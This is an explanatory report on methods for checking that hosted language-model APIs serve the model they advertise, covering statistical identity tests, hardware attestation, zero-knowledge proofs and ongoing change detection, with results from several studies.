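A developer that recognised an evaluator's account could send its requests to a better version of the model, so the evaluator has good reason to hide its identity. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes a mix of anonymous accounts, accounts with credits and access keys that companies supply for benchmarking. Comparing results from the anonymous accounts with results from the supplied keys could reveal special treatment. A developer could also recognise the questions, so the evaluator needs new questions that resemble ordinary traffic.

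An evaluator checking whether a released model matches the version submitted for testing should buy access directly from the developer or an authorised host. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. An evaluator who used one of these resellers might wrongly accuse Google of releasing a weaker model than it had submitted.

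### Statistical identity tests

An evaluator can tell two models apart using questions that have no right answer. For example, models asked to pick a colour at random may favour different ones, and such preferences can differ far more than the models' scores. Suppose an evaluator asks two endpoints for a colour 50 times each, and one answers "blue" 30 times and the other 15 times. That gap is three standard errors, from 100 one-word answers. The benchmark in the earlier example needed 1,000 answers to show a gap of 1.5 standard errors.

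Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed the method on which most later work builds. The auditor sends 25 prompts to each endpoint about ten times and keeps up to 50 tokens of each reply. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the tokens match. It then calculates

D = (average matches within A) + (average matches within B) − 2 × (average matches between A and B)

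D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much the two endpoints' replies differ. Suppose two replies from the same endpoint match at 20 positions on average, while two replies from different endpoints match at only 17. D is then 20 + 20 − (2 × 17), or 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the endpoints many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the endpoints probably differ.

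In trials with known changes, the test's median detection rate across compressed or watermarked versions was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from the genuine Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

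A detected difference doesn't always mean that a model has become worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. Evaluators can therefore use an identity test to see that they need a new performance test, but not to predict its result.

The 2024 test can miss partial substitution, in which a host answers some requests with a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when 20% of the replies came from a compressed version. It can also raise a false alarm over a trivial difference. One service omitted the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position, and the test flagged the service in 100% of trials. When Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the rate fell to 21%.

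Zhu and colleagues compare whole replies rather than the text at each position. For each prompt, they get one reply from the service and 100 from their own copy of the model. They score each reply by how unusual its words are for their copy, then rank the service's reply among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test requires the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model.

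In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only text. It uses five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, much like the colour example, and combines the evidence from all five. They tested it on 16 recent models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with each model posing as each of the others.

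*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, focuses on partial substitution, where only some replies come from a different model. It scores how unlikely each reply is under the genuine model, adjusts the scores for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the replies that are still very unlikely. The adjustment accounts for a changed temperature, which affects all the replies, but not for the few odd replies that a substituted model adds.

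| Test | Replies from the service per audit | Result | What the auditor needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 64% average detection of a 4-bit Llama model, but 5% for an 8-bit Gemma model | The weights |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models studied in detail | A trusted endpoint |
| *API-TAIL* | 200 | At least 69% detection in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of replies substituted | The weights |

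The results are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. Zhu and colleagues averaged their detection rates over every share of substituted replies, from none to all, which lowers the rates. Even so, their 5% rate for the 8-bit Gemma model is no better than chance, since a test at the 5% level flags identical models about that often.

### When a new setting counts as a new model

Most of these researchers want to catch hosts that secretly swap one model for another, so they count alarms caused by a new system prompt or temperature as false alarms. Such alarms are common. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit when Miao and colleagues gave it a persona, a long irrelevant context or an instruction to favour certain options, even though its weights hadn't changed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt.

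Making the test tolerant of such changes reduces its power to detect substitutions. *API-TAIL* sets its alarm threshold high enough to allow for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With the same allowance, adapted versions of the tests by Gao and by Zhu never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. TokenRhythm Technologies was comparing its own method with its rivals', but the trade-off applies to any method.

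*API-TAIL* kept false alarms below 7% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model, but its ability to detect a substitute could depend on who ran the substitute. When Qwen3.6-27B supplied 10% of the replies from an endpoint labeled as Qwen3.8-27B, the test detected it 69% of the time if the substitute ran on one outside host, but never if it ran on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

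*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time, a change in reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a small temperature change only 8% of the time. Flagging a change in reasoning effort would be a false alarm for someone looking for a swapped model, but a useful warning for someone checking whether a published score still applies.

AI agents need different probes because much of what they do is call tools. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of checkpoints in its trial. *CertClaim* (2026) objects that a new system prompt may also change these choices. It adds that an authorised variant may resemble another model more than its own reference, and that an unauthorised derivative may still resemble the original more than any other model.

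An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by recording the settings along with the replies. During a pre-release test, it could collect 5,000 reference answers, as Miao and colleagues did for between $0.06 and $0.96 per model. After the launch, it could send 250 requests with the same settings for less than 5 cents. Arena could use this method to check the written confirmations it requests from developers. Safety testers would often find a difference, since developers commonly make late changes to a checkpoint.

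### Proof from hardware or cryptography

All the tests so far infer which model is running from its answers. A trusted execution environment can provide more direct evidence. This is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the computer's operator can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software and weights that run inside it, then signs the hashes with a key from the manufacturer to produce an attestation. A customer can compare the hashes in the attestation with those from the version the evaluator tested, without the developer revealing the weights.

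Cai and colleagues measured how much the sealed system slowed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Nvidia's H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, the model produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds, or 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. A busy service would lose little output, but the test used a small model on a single chip, and the largest models run on many chips.

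Hardware attestation requires more work from the developer than any of the statistical tests. The developer needs suitable hardware, software that outsiders can inspect, and a way for them to verify the hash of the weights. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, instead of the developer, about which files are running. The attestation must also cover the system prompt and other settings, or the developer could change those freely.

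A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The operator attaches a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights. Generating the proof is still far too slow for ordinary use. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2024 the zkLLM system needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. It also describes TOPLOC, a 2025 method that needs much less computation because it replaces the full proof with compact hashes, but the operator still has to cooperate.

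### Hosted models change after the check

Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes a check in one period may use a different model in the next. The change may be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point, affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

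Repeated checks have to be cheap. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, partly because the server processes each request alongside other people's. Averaging several requests removes most of that noise, and the method can then detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the 2024 test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, returned the probabilities.

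Their 2026 method works with text alone. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose its most probable next token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. The researchers search for rare prompts on which two tokens are almost tied and the model switches between them. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears. With five such prompts and three replies to each, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year. Given one changed and one unchanged model at random, the method would give the changed one the higher score about 90% of the time.

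Frequent checks also need a strict threshold. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a model that never changed. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the measured difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

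Nobody confirmed those changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosting companies, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may have made no difference to customers.

The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One had a documented cause. On 29 January, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral 7B to Ministral 3 14B, a different model twice the size, and announced this in its public changelog. Any customer who read the changelog could tell that older scores for Mistral 7B no longer applied to the model served under that name.
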